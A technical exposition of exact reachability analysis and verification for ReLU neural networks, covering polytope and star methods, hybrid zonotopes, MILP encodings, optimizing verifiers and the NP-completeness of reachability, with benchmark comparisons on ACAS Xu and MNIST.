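A unit is undecided on a piece if its input takes both signs there. Only undecided units split a piece, so the number of pieces is often far below 2^n. Xiang and colleagues tested ExactReach on a network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven units, all with random weights. The upper limit for 49 units is about 560 trillion polytopes. On the cube where each input runs from −1 to 1, the algorithm found 20 polytopes after the first layer and 1,250 at the end. The calculation took 21 minutes on a personal computer of the time, or 12 minutes with four cores in parallel. As a check, they ran the network on 8,000 inputs and found every output inside the computed set. This test could detect outputs missing from the set, but not unreachable ones included by mistake.

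Geometry explains part of the difference. Each unit in the first layer switches along a flat boundary, and n flat boundaries divide a space of d dimensions into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Seven planes in three dimensions give at most 64 regions, not 128. For 50 units and five inputs the limit is about 2.4 million, compared with about 10^15 possible patterns. In later layers the pieces are already small, so many of them lie entirely on one side of a unit's boundary and need no cut.

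Low-dimensional inputs therefore limit the number of pieces. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a network with two inputs and 40 ReLU units to approximate cos(x1) + sin(x2). Only 829 of its 2^40 possible patterns occur on the input region. With many inputs, all 2^n patterns of n units can occur, as they do when each unit receives a different input ranging from −1 to 1.

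The number of units alone doesn't predict the number of pieces. Yang and colleagues computed exact sets for four networks with three inputs each, derived from a simulated control loop. The networks with 1,427 and 2,292 units both had 25,312 pieces. The network with 3,057 units had 462,833 pieces and took more than five and a half hours, while the largest, with 3,822 units, had 236,062. According to *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), listing all the polytopes is feasible for networks with thousands of units, but most modern networks have an order of magnitude more units.

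### Face lattices and the aircraft networks

Affine maps of stars take little computation, but finding the undecided units requires solving many LPs. Yang and colleagues replaced these LPs with each polytope's face lattice, which records which faces contain which others. A polytope's faces are its corners, edges, flat sides and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

To test whether a boundary cuts a polytope, the algorithm calculates the unit's input at every corner. If the signs differ, the boundary cuts the polytope. Each edge with ends on opposite sides gets a new corner where the boundary crosses it. Each two-dimensional face that the boundary crosses gets a new edge, and so on for higher-dimensional faces. The containment relations among the new faces follow from those among the old ones, so the algorithm can assemble both pieces without solving an LP. In the small network, x1 + x2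 equals 2, 0, 0 and −2 at the square's corners, so the first unit's boundary cuts the square, passing through two of its corners.

A map that flattens a polytope merges some of its faces, so the algorithm keeps the lattice of the original input piece and the affine map from inputs to current values, and translates each unit's boundary back into the input space. The lattice grows quickly with the number of inputs. A box in d dimensions has 3^d faces, counting the box itself, which is 243 in five dimensions, so the method suits networks with few inputs.

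The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks to approximate a very large lookup table of advice. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. The five inputs are the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system advises the option with the lowest score.

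Yang and colleagues compared face lattices with the exact stars in NNV, a verification tool that Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe in *NNV*. The comparison ran on a desktop computer with a limit of five hours per network. Each running time in the table is a total for 45 networks.

| Safety property | Exact stars, as measured by Yang and colleagues | Exact stars, as measured by Tran and colleagues | Face lattices |
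|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 711,271 s, with 31 networks unfinished | not reported | 31,312 s |
| 3 | 7,457 s | 1,371 s | 511 s |
| 4 | 1,157 s | 470 s | 296 s |

Yang and colleagues measured face lattices as about 15 times faster than stars on property 3 and 4 times faster on property 4. Against the star times in the NNV paper, the advantage shrinks to 2.7 and 1.6 times, even though that paper used four cores and Yang and colleagues used eight. A good part of the apparent gain may therefore come from the version or settings of NNV. The advantage is clearer on property 1, which covers a large input range, because face lattices finished all 45 networks. Tran and colleagues omitted ExactReach-style polyhedra from their comparison because that method ran out of time on most of the networks.

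Newer code isn't always faster than these older times. Antal and colleagues' exact star program, run on 16 cores with a limit of 48 hours, averaged almost ten hours per network on property 1 and 279 seconds on property 3. Face lattices had averaged about 12 minutes on property 1 and about 11 seconds on property 3.

Computing the whole output set takes longer than checking one property. For property 1, ReluVal, which only checks whether an unsafe output exists, took 467 seconds, and the face-lattice method took about 67 times as long. But the exact set can be reused for other properties with the same input region. Property 2 is one of these, so Yang and colleagues needed only 255 seconds to check it against the sets they had already computed, while ReluVal took 28,019 seconds. The total time for both properties was roughly the same with either method.

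More recent work on these networks often computes an enclosure instead of the exact output set. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), three existing tools took on average between 0.16 and 5.9 seconds per network to bound the outputs for property 1. The computers differ, but most of the difference from 12 minutes is surely because an enclosure is easier to compute. Exact star methods are still used for small networks, but Wang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they are often infeasible for very large networks or high-dimensional inputs.

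An exact set can still be worth the longer computation. Antal and colleagues checked two properties for each of eight small networks that control a hovering drone. Using exact stars, they proved 9 of the 16 cases and refuted 3, while the other 4 reached the 48-hour limit. The approximate version, which encloses the outputs in a single star instead of splitting, took at most 66 seconds to compute each set but proved none of the 16.

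### Hybrid zonotopes

Another approach describes the whole union at once instead of listing its pieces. A zonotope is a star whose coefficients each range from −1 to 1 with no other restrictions. A constrained zonotope adds linear equations that the coefficients must satisfy. A hybrid zonotope adds further coefficients that must be either −1 or 1. Each setting of these binary coefficients gives one constrained zonotope (possibly empty), so a hybrid zonotope with n binary coefficients can describe a union of up to 2^n pieces.

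Ortiz and colleagues showed that one binary coefficient per ReLU unit is enough. The graph of ReLU on an interval from −a to a consists of two straight segments, which are adjacent sides of a parallelogram. One shifted copy of the parallelogram touches the original only along the first segment, and another touches it only along the second. The graph is therefore the intersection of the original with the union of the two copies, and the binary coefficient selects which copy to use. Linear equations connect the units according to the network's weights. A network with n units needs n binary coefficients, about 4n continuous ones and 3n equations. The small network needs two binary coefficients, whose four settings correspond to its four activation patterns.

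The description is compact and easy to build, but it can be hard to use. Finding an output's greatest value, or testing whether the set contains an unsafe point, requires mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is LP with some variables restricted to whole numbers. In the worst case, the solver may still have to consider a very large number of settings of the binary variables.

How well this works depends on the number of undecided units. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods implemented in that tool. On a network with 75 ReLU units that detects failed mooring lines on offshore platforms, hybrid zonotopes proved all four safety properties in 6.3 seconds, while methods that repeatedly split the problem and enclose each part took 95 seconds or more. On 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each, hybrid zonotopes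 settled only 36, while the best splitting method settled 185. On an image network with 2.5 million parameters, hybrid zonotopes ran out of time on every problem.

In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022), computing an exact set as a single hybrid zonotope took less time than computing it as a list of many constrained zonotopes. But simplifying the result can produce a large description. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) describes the convex hull of the inputs for which the output of a network with only 20 ReLU units exceeds a threshold, and this description has 2,047 coefficients and 1,792 constraints.

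Zhang and Xu (2026) developed a method for recurrent networks, which feed earlier internal values back into later steps, in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes*. The user can limit the number of binary coefficients. The method ranks the undecided units by how much area relaxing each one would add, then relaxes some of them to stay within the limit. If the limit is high enough, the computed set is exact.

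### Reading extremes from the finished set

Finding the maximum of a logit over a list of polytopes or stars takes one LP per piece. Each LP gives the maximum on its piece, and the largest of these is the overall maximum. In the small network, the four LPs for y1 give 3, 3, 3 and 1, so the maximum of y1 is 3.

The same method works for any weighted sum of outputs. The largest margin y1 − y2 is 5 on the triangle and on the segment ending at (3, −2), and 1 on the other two pieces. The smallest margin is 1 on every piece. The margin's range is therefore [1, 5], as before.

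With more than two labels, an LP isn't enough to find the range of a confidence, because softmax is not linear. The reciprocal of label i's confidence is the sum of e^(yj − yi) over all labels j, which is a convex function of the logits. Standard methods can efficiently minimize this function over a piece to find the greatest confidence. Finding the least confidence means maximizing the function, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. Checking all the corners is easy with a face lattice, which already lists them, but a star may have too many corners to list.

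### Tracing outputs back to inputs

The pieces also determine which inputs lead to a given part of the output set. Each piece comes from a known part of the input region, on which the network is an affine function y = Mx + d. If the required outputs are those satisfying Hy ≤ g, substituting Mx + d for y gives the linear inequalities HMx ≤ g − Hd on the inputs. Adding these to the inequalities that define the input piece gives a polytope (or an empty set), and the union of these sets over all pieces contains exactly the inputs in X with the required outputs.

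For example, the inputs that give y1 ≥ 2 in the small network can be found one triangle at a time. On the right triangle of the square, y1 is 2·x1 + 1, so the condition is x1 ≥ 0.5. On the top triangle it is x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and on the bottom triangle x1 − x2 ≥ 1. No input in the left triangle qualifies. Together these inputs cover 1.25 of the square's 4 units of area. They form a non-convex set, since it contains (0, 1) and (0, −1) but not their midpoint (0, 0). The corresponding set of outputs is convex, so a convex set of outputs can come from a non-convex set of inputs.

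Tracing outputs back to their inputs is useful when a safety check fails. Property 2 for ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score. Yang and colleagues found that one of the networks violates it, and they computed the exact set of inputs in the property's input region that do so, a union of 104 polytopes. Antal and colleagues did the same for a network that controls a thermostat. The network should turn the heater off when the temperature is between 22 and 23 degrees, but two of the output stars had the heater on. Each of these stars can be traced back to all the inputs that cause its part of the error, whereas an ordinary test would reveal only one faulty input at a time.

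Exact backward tracing relies on the network's affine pieces, so it has the same limits as the forward calculation. Albool and Shoukry (2026) note in *BernBRS* that it has largely been confined to networks made of such pieces, such as ReLU networks. For networks with polynomial activation functions, they instead compute an inner set, in which every input leads to the chosen outputs, and an outer set, which contains all such inputs. Inputs in the outer set but not the inner set remain unclassified.

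## How is the exact greatest value of one output found?

Finding the greatest value of one output does not require computing the whole reachable output set. The usual method is to encode the network as linear constraints with binary variables and give the problem to a MILP solver, which searches over activation patterns and can often rule out many at once. The same method finds the least value of an output y by maximizing −y.

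### A ReLU as four inequalities

Suppose that a unit's input z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe its output h using a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- h ≥ z
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- h ≤ u·a

If a = 1, then h ≤ z − l(1 − a) becomes h ≤ z. Since h ≥ z as well, h equals z, and h ≥ 0 means that z cannot be negative. The remaining inequality, h ≤ u, holds because z ≤ u. If a = 0, then h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0. Since h ≥ 0 as well, h is 0, and h ≥ z means that z cannot be positive. The remaining inequality, 0 ≤ z − l, holds because z ≥ l. Every solution therefore has h = max(0, z). Conversely, for any z between l and u, we can satisfy all four inequalities by setting h = max(0, z) and choosing a = 1 if z is positive and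 a = 0 otherwise. The encoding therefore allows exactly the pairs of z and h that the unit can produce.

A unit whose input never changes sign needs no binary variable. If u ≤ 0, then h = 0, and if l ≥ 0, then h = z.

The small network needs two binary variables. Both z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 range from −2 to 2 on the square, so the program for y1 is:

maximize h1 + h2 + 1, subject to

- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
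- h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − a1), h1 ≤ 2·a1
- h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2(1 − a2), h2 ≤ 2·a2
- a1 and a2 are each 0 or 1

Each setting of a1 and a2 corresponds to one activation pattern, so the optimum is the largest of the four maxima found earlier, which is 3. The solver also returns an input that produces this value, such as (1, 0).

Earlier encodings used one large constant M in place of both −l and u. Lomuscio and Maganti proved that, with a sufficiently large M, an output set is reachable exactly when the constraints have a solution. Liu and colleagues add that M must be at least as large as the absolute value of every l and u. A smaller M excludes valid inputs. With M = 0.5, for example, the constraints for the small network would exclude every input where x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The solver would report a maximum of 2 for y1, although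 the network can output 3.

### Why loose bounds slow the solver

If M is larger than necessary, the solver still finds the right answer but takes longer. A MILP solver first relaxes the problem to an ordinary LP by letting each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. The maximum of this relaxed problem is at least as high as the true maximum. The solver then fixes binary variables one at a time, and drops a case once its relaxed maximum is no higher than an output value that some input is known to produce.

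When a can be a fraction, h ≤ z − l(1 − a) and h ≤ u·a together allow h to be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l). In the small network, this gives h1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2, so the relaxed maximum of y1 is 4. If we replace the bounds −2 and 2 with −M and M, the relaxed maximum becomes M + 2, which is 12 for M = 10 and 1,002 for M = 1,000. With a larger relaxed maximum, the solver has to fix more variables before it can drop a case.

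MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' tool, therefore spends time computing bounds before the main search. It first uses interval arithmetic, which combines the lowest and highest possible values of a unit's inputs. It solves LPs for tighter bounds only if the unit could still be either active or inactive.

On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, MIPVerify took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Replacing each unit's bounds l and u by −M and M, where M was the larger of −l and u for that unit, raised the average to 4,598 seconds. The main search slowed from 0.08 to 133 seconds. Most of the extra time went into computing the bounds, probably because loose constraints in early layers leave more units undecided in later ones.

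The method can handle thousands of ReLUs because few of them are undecided. On average, only 121 of the 4,804 could switch within the permitted changes. In a network with the same layout but different training, 546 could switch, and the method took 136 seconds on average.

Even with the best possible l and u, the relaxed constraints allow some false outputs. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) give the example of h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) with both inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 0) the true output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow 0.25. Adding the inequality h ≤ 0.5·x2, which holds for every true input-output pair of this unit, removes the false value. They derived all the inequalities needed for the tightest description of a single ReLU on a box. On MNIST verification problems, adding a few rounds of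 these inequalities made the commercial solver Gurobi faster by orders of magnitude.

### Bisection with a yes-or-no verifier

A tool that only answers yes-or-no questions can also find a maximum. Start with an interval [L, U] that contains it, and ask whether any input in X gives an output of at least d, the midpoint. If the answer is yes, raise L to d. If it is no, lower U to d. Each call halves the interval, so narrowing it to a width of δ takes

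log2((U − L)/δ)

calls, rounded up.

For y1, the input (−1, 0) gives 1, and h1 and h2 are each at most 2, so the maximum lies between 1 and 5. Narrowing this interval to a tolerance of 0.001 takes 12 calls. The first call tests whether y1 can be at least 3, and it can. The other 11 calls all return no, which leaves an interval from 3 to about 3.00098. Making the tolerance ten times smaller adds only three or four calls.

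The number of verifier calls is modest, but each one can take a lot of computation. Strong and colleagues point out that the verifier searches much of the same space again in each call.

### SHERLOCK's climb and check

SHERLOCK, the range-finding tool by Dutta and colleagues, uses quick local climbs to reduce the number of slow searches. Here f is the output to be maximized and δ is the tolerance.

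1. Pick an input x in X.
2. Find the linear region that contains x. Since f is affine there, an LP can find its greatest value on the part of the region inside X. Move x to an input that gives this value, and repeat until f(x) stops rising.
3. Use a MILP to look for an input in X whose output is at least f(x) + δ.
4. If there is one, make it the new x and go back to step 2. Otherwise, report u = f(x) + δ.

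The loop must end because f(x) rises by at least δ each time the MILP finds a better input, and step 2 never lowers it. Since f has a greatest value f* on X, the MILP can find a better input at most (f* − f(x0))/δ times, where x0 is the first input. When it finds none, no input reaches u = f(x) + δ, so f(x) ≤ f* < u. The reported value u is therefore greater than f* by at most δ.

Suppose SHERLOCK runs on the small network, starting at (−1, 0) with δ = 0.001. Both units are inactive there, so y1 is 1 throughout the left triangle and its gradient is zero. The local search therefore stops at 1, far below the true maximum. The MILP then looks for an input with y1 ≥ 1.001 and might return (0.5, 0.25), where y1 = 2. This point is in the right triangle, where y1 = 2·x1 + 1, so the next LP raises y1 to 3. A second MILP finds no input with y1 ≥ 3.001, and SHERLOCK reports 3.001. If the first MILP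 had returned a point in the top or bottom triangle, the local search from there would also have reached 3.

This run needs two MILPs, compared with 12 verifier calls for bisection, but the proof only guarantees that the method finishes within 2,001 MILPs from the same starting point. In Dutta and colleagues' tests on random networks, the method averaged between 2 and 24 iterations for each type of network, although one network took 407.

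The same tests compared SHERLOCK with Reluplex, an early yes-or-no verifier run repeatedly in a bisection. With a limit of 20 minutes per network, SHERLOCK finished 953 of 1,400 random networks and Reluplex finished 337. Neither finished any of the 100 networks with ten inputs, five layers of 50 units and half of their weights nonzero. Six other networks were trained to imitate functions of two inputs. SHERLOCK finished each of these within ten minutes, but Reluplex failed to finish four of them within an hour.

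These results favor SHERLOCK, even though its tolerance was ten times smaller. But the Reluplex code was a prototype, and many of its runs stopped early with an error. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the verifier from that of calling it repeatedly.

### Building the maximum into Marabou

Strong and colleagues avoid repeated calls by modifying the verifier Marabou, a later implementation of the Reluplex algorithm. They call the new version MarabouOpt.

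Marabou searches through partial activation patterns, where some units are fixed as active or inactive and the others are still open. For an open unit, it replaces h = max(0, z) with h ≥ z and h ≥ 0, and keeps the known bounds on z and h. The ordinary verifier uses an LP to check whether these constraints have a solution. MarabouOpt gives the LP an objective, so the LP's maximum is an upper bound on the output for every input that fits the partial pattern. If this bound is no better than the best value found so far, MarabouOpt drops the case. If the LP's solution satisfies every ReLU exactly, its value is a real output and may become the new best value. Otherwise, MarabouOpt fixes another unit and examines both cases. Once every unit is fixed, the LP is exact, so the search must end.

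For y1 in the small network, the first LP can set both h1 and h2 to 2 and gives a bound of 5, which no input reaches. Fixing h1 as active still gives 5, because at (1, 1) the LP can set h2 to 2 although its true value is 0. With h1 active, fixing h2 as active lowers the bound to 3, which an input reaches, and fixing h2 as inactive also gives 3. Fixing h1 as inactive gives a bound of 3 as well, so 3 is the greatest value of y1 and the search ends.

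Strong and colleagues compared MarabouOpt with MIPVerify and with a bisection search that calls ordinary Marabou until the interval is narrower than 0.0001. Each query had a limit of two hours on one processor. The goal was to find the greatest output or margin in half of the query sets, and the smallest input change that produces a given kind of output in the rest. TinyTaxiNet is a group of networks with 32 to 128 ReLUs that use a tiny camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the center line of a taxiway.

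| Task | Queries | Solved by MIPVerify | Solved by bisection | Solved by MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest output, TinyTaxiNet | 180 | 180 | 120 | 126 |
| Greatest margin, ACAS Xu | 180 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Smallest input change, ACAS Xu | 225 | 138 | 123 | 174 |
| Smallest input change, MNIST | 200 | 61 | 29 | 14 |

MarabouOpt solved more queries than bisection on three of the four sets, but only about half as many on the fourth, MNIST. Together, the three methods solved 522 of the 785 queries. MIPVerify alone solved 86 of these, and MarabouOpt alone solved 36, so Strong and colleagues call the two tools complementary.

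MIPVerify looks like the better choice for finding greatest outputs and margins. It solved 270 of the 360 queries, compared with 223 for MarabouOpt. On the ACAS Xu margins, MarabouOpt solved seven more queries but took about 638 seconds per solved query, compared with 13 seconds for MIPVerify. The two tools didn't solve the same set of queries, so these times aren't a direct comparison of speed. MarabouOpt's clearest advantage is in finding the smallest input changes for ACAS Xu.

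These timings are out of date. Strong and colleagues did not use Marabou's parallel mode, and the verifier has changed since then. The version described in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) combines a specialized convex optimization procedure with methods that compute enclosures, and splits queries to work on the parts in parallel.

### How close gradient attacks come

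Gradient attacks also search for extreme outputs, but they can't prove that no better input exists. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that raises the output. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many steps and returns to X whenever a step leaves it. L-BFGS uses the slope and an estimate of how the slope changes. Every output these methods find is a lower bound on the maximum, because a real input produces it.

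Strong and colleagues ran all three methods on the queries about greatest outputs and margins. The median times were 0.13 seconds for FGSM, 0.19 for PGD and 0.35 for L-BFGS. L-BFGS came closest to the exact maxima. Many results were nearly right, but some were far off.

The gaps matter when someone uses an attack to measure robustness. On the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues used PGD to look for misclassified versions of each test image. PGD found one for 4.11% of the images, but one existed for 4.38%. For a network of the same design trained and tested with pixel changes of up to 0.4, PGD found one for 39.22%, but one existed for 48.98%. An attack can therefore miss more failures when the input region is larger.

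### Newer optimizing verifiers

Some newer tools combine attacks with proven bounds and report the gap between them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of the verifier α,β-CROWN that minimizes or maximizes an output. It splits the input box into smaller boxes and computes a proven bound for each, and it uses PGD to search for inputs that give better values. It drops any box whose bound rules out a value better than the best found so far. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. When the time budget runs out, the true optimum lies between the best value found and the most optimistic bound among the remaining boxes, an interval that may be narrow enough for practical purposes.

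*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop to find the smallest margin, but replaces PGD with a different local search. It writes each undecided unit as z = p − q and h = p, where p and q are nonnegative and p·q = 0. One of p and q must be zero, so h is exactly max(0, z), with no binary variable. A nonlinear solver can then search for a small margin, although it may find only a local minimum. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, with pixel changes of up to 0.01, the margins found by this search were on average 0.0005 from the true minimum, compared with 0.17 for PGD.

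In their tests, MILP times grew almost exponentially with the number of binary variables, and many runs reached the limit of 2,500 seconds. The local search took at most 30 seconds on problems with fewer than about 180 binary variables, but it only finds good inputs. The MILP solver must also prove that no better input exists, which is harder. They plot the complete loop's speedup over MILP for a single difficult image, and that speedup depends strongly on how large a gap the user accepts.

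The published pseudocode for E-Globe also contains an error. After splitting a problem, it takes the largest of the subproblems' lower bounds as the overall lower bound. The true minimum could be in any of the remaining subproblems, so the overall bound has to be the smallest of their lower bounds. With the printed rule, the loop could stop too early and report an unsafe network as safe.

### When a margin can replace the confidence

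A MILP needs a linear objective, so it can maximize a margin but not a softmax confidence. With two labels, maximizing the margin also maximizes the confidence. Margins can also be used to check whether a label always has the highest logit, with any number of labels. One way is to minimize the label's margin over each rival separately. Tjeng and colleagues instead encode the highest rival logit with one binary variable per rival, exactly one of which must be 1. They first remove any label whose logit can never be the highest, to reduce the number of variables.

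With more than two labels, margins can sometimes settle a question about confidence too. Suppose there are ten labels and we want to know whether the confidence in one of them always stays at or above 90%. Let d be the smallest margin that this label has over any rival anywhere in X. The sum in the softmax formula has nine terms, each at most e^(−d), so the confidence is always at least

1 / (1 + 9·e^(−d)).

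The confidence is at least 90% when d is 4.40 or more. If d is below 2.19, some input has a margin so small that a single rival brings the confidence below 90%. Between these values, d alone doesn't determine whether the confidence can fall below 90%, because that also depends on how many rivals are close at the same input. Using a separate minimum for each rival gives a tighter lower bound, though not always an exact one.

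We have to optimize the confidence itself to find its exact extremes. Minimizing its reciprocal gives the greatest confidence, as it does with a finished output set, but the solver must now handle binary variables as well as a convex objective. The least confidence is again harder to find. Strong and colleagues suggest adding layers that approximate a nonlinear objective, but this introduces an approximation error that we must bound separately. The α,β-CROWN tutorial recommends adding the objective's formula to the network as an extra output. If we add softmax this way, the tool can bound the confidence directly.

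## How hard is the reachability problem?

In the worst case, every exact method described so far takes time that grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units. Probably no exact method can avoid this growth, because the decision version of the reachability problem is NP-complete. It stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and small random changes to the weights do not make it easy.

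### What NP-completeness means

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, a completed Sudoku grid certifies that the puzzle has a solution, and it is easy to check even when it is hard to find. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time are at most some polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

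A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time method, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

Most of the hardness proofs here start from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X1 or not X2 or X3", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. To prove that reachability is NP-hard, it is enough to show how to convert any such formula, in polynomial time, into a reachability question about a network that has the same answer.

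### Activation patterns as certificates

The decision version of the problem is whether some input in X gives an output in Y, where linear inequalities describe both sets. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) use an activation pattern, with one bit per ReLU unit, as the certificate for "yes". Once the pattern is fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time.

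For example, suppose we ask whether y1 can be at least 3 in the small network. The pattern with both units active is a certificate. Its LP has the constraints x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and 2·x1 + 1 ≥ 3 on the square, and (1, 0) is a solution. If we ask about 3.5 instead, none of the four patterns gives an LP with a solution, and this method has to check all four to show that 3.5 is unreachable.

A "no" answer therefore has no obvious short certificate. One activation pattern is enough to refute a safety property, but proving the property may require ruling out exponentially many patterns.

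In the longer version of their paper, Sälzer and Lange extend the argument to any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces. The certificate then records which piece each unit uses. They also note that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of such units is bounded. With ten ReLU units there are at most 1,024 LPs to solve, however many inputs the network has.

### Mistakes in the first proofs

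Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness in 2017, in the paper that introduced Reluplex, and Ruan and colleagues published another in 2018. Sälzer and Lange accept the conclusion but found mistakes in both proofs.

Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, since anyone can run the network on it and check the output. But inputs are real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits, and the proof did not show that a short enough input always exists. The argument from activation patterns shows that one does, because an LP with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one with a polynomial number of digits.

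The other mistake was in the proof of hardness. The network's inputs stand for true (1) and false (0), but they can also take any value in between, so the network needs a test that only 0 and 1 pass. With a tolerance of 0.1, Katz and colleagues' test was

ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9),

which was supposed to lie between 0 and 0.1 only if x was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. In fact every x from 0 to 1 passes. At x = 0.5, for instance, the result is 0.

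This mistake invalidates the construction. For each clause, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − v1 − v2 − v3), where v1, v2 and v3 are the values of the clause's three terms, and the clause counts as satisfied if the result is 1. If every input is 0.5, every term is also 0.5, whether or not it contains a "not", so every clause gives 1. The network's output would therefore indicate that every formula can be satisfied.

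Sälzer and Lange replaced the test with

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Their general theorem puts no limits on the inputs, but since only 0 and 1 pass the test, restricting the inputs to the unit box (each between 0 and 1) doesn't change the answer. Katz and colleagues made a different repair to the hardness proof in an extended version of their paper, but left the gap about the length of the input.

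Ruan and colleagues' proof treated any negative number as "false". This fails because the signs of two numbers don't determine the sign of their sum. For example, −3 + 2 is negative, but −1 + 2 is positive. Sälzer and Lange did not repair this proof, since the other proof already established the result.

### A network whose greatest output counts satisfied clauses

Sälzer and Lange also proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output on the unit box. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves the same with a construction that uses four ReLUs for each clause and has a simple formula for the greatest output.

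Each variable has one input x between 0 and 1. A term such as X1 has the value v = x1, and "not X1" has the value v = 1 − x1. For a clause whose terms have the values v1, v2 and v3, the network computes

(2/3)·[ReLU(v1 − 1/2) + ReLU(v2 − 1/2) + ReLU(v3 − 1/2)] − ReLU((v1 + v2 + v3)/3 − 1/3).

The network's output is the sum of these expressions over all clauses. Here is the calculation for one clause:

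| Values of the three terms | First three ReLUs, weighted | Last ReLU | Clause output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

Each true term adds 1/3, and the last ReLU subtracts the excess when more than one term is true. A satisfied clause therefore contributes 1/3 and an unsatisfied one contributes 0.

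It remains to show that inputs between 0 and 1 can't do better. Let δ be the distance from v to the nearer of 0 and 1. Then (2/3)·ReLU(v − 1/2) equals (v − δ)/3, because δ = v when v is below 1/2 and δ = 1 − v otherwise. Write L for the average of the clause's three values and D for the sum of their three distances. The clause output becomes

L − D/3 − ReLU(L − 1/3) = min(L, 1/3) − D/3.

Now round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with 1/2 going to 1. If the rounded inputs satisfy the clause, its output rises to 1/3 or was already 1/3, since the formula never exceeds 1/3. If they don't satisfy it, all three terms rounded down to 0, so each v equals its δ and L = D/3. The output before rounding was then min(D/3, 1/3) − D/3, which is at most 0, and after rounding it is exactly 0. Rounding never lowers the output of any clause, so some input made only of 0s and 1s gives the greatest output.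 For a formula with m clauses, that output is

(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

The 3SAT instance can be satisfied exactly when the greatest output is m/3, so a polynomial-time method for finding the greatest output would solve 3SAT in polynomial time. Soltanalian also compared the formula with MILP solutions for 18 random networks of 72 to 188 ReLUs, and the two agreed to within rounding error.

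### Hardness on every kind of region

The problem remains hard when inputs are not restricted to the unit box. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that, for networks with one hidden layer, one output and no biases, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input gives a positive output.

This theorem allows unbounded inputs, but a scaling argument extends it to bounded regions. Without biases, halving the input halves the output, so if a positive output occurs anywhere, one also occurs arbitrarily close to the origin. Suitable biases move the origin to any chosen point. The problem is therefore NP-hard on every input region that contains a ball, including every box with positive width in each direction. Froese, Grillo and Skutella say that hardness for one hidden layer and one output was previously open,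 but Sälzer and Lange had already proved it for the unit box.

The proof uses graph cuts. A cut divides the nodes of a graph into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Give each node i an input xi, and for each edge between nodes i and j add its weight times

ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi) = |xi − xj|.

If the inputs are 1 in one group and 0 in the other, the output is the weight of the cut. Deciding whether any cut has positive weight is NP-complete when edge weights can be negative.

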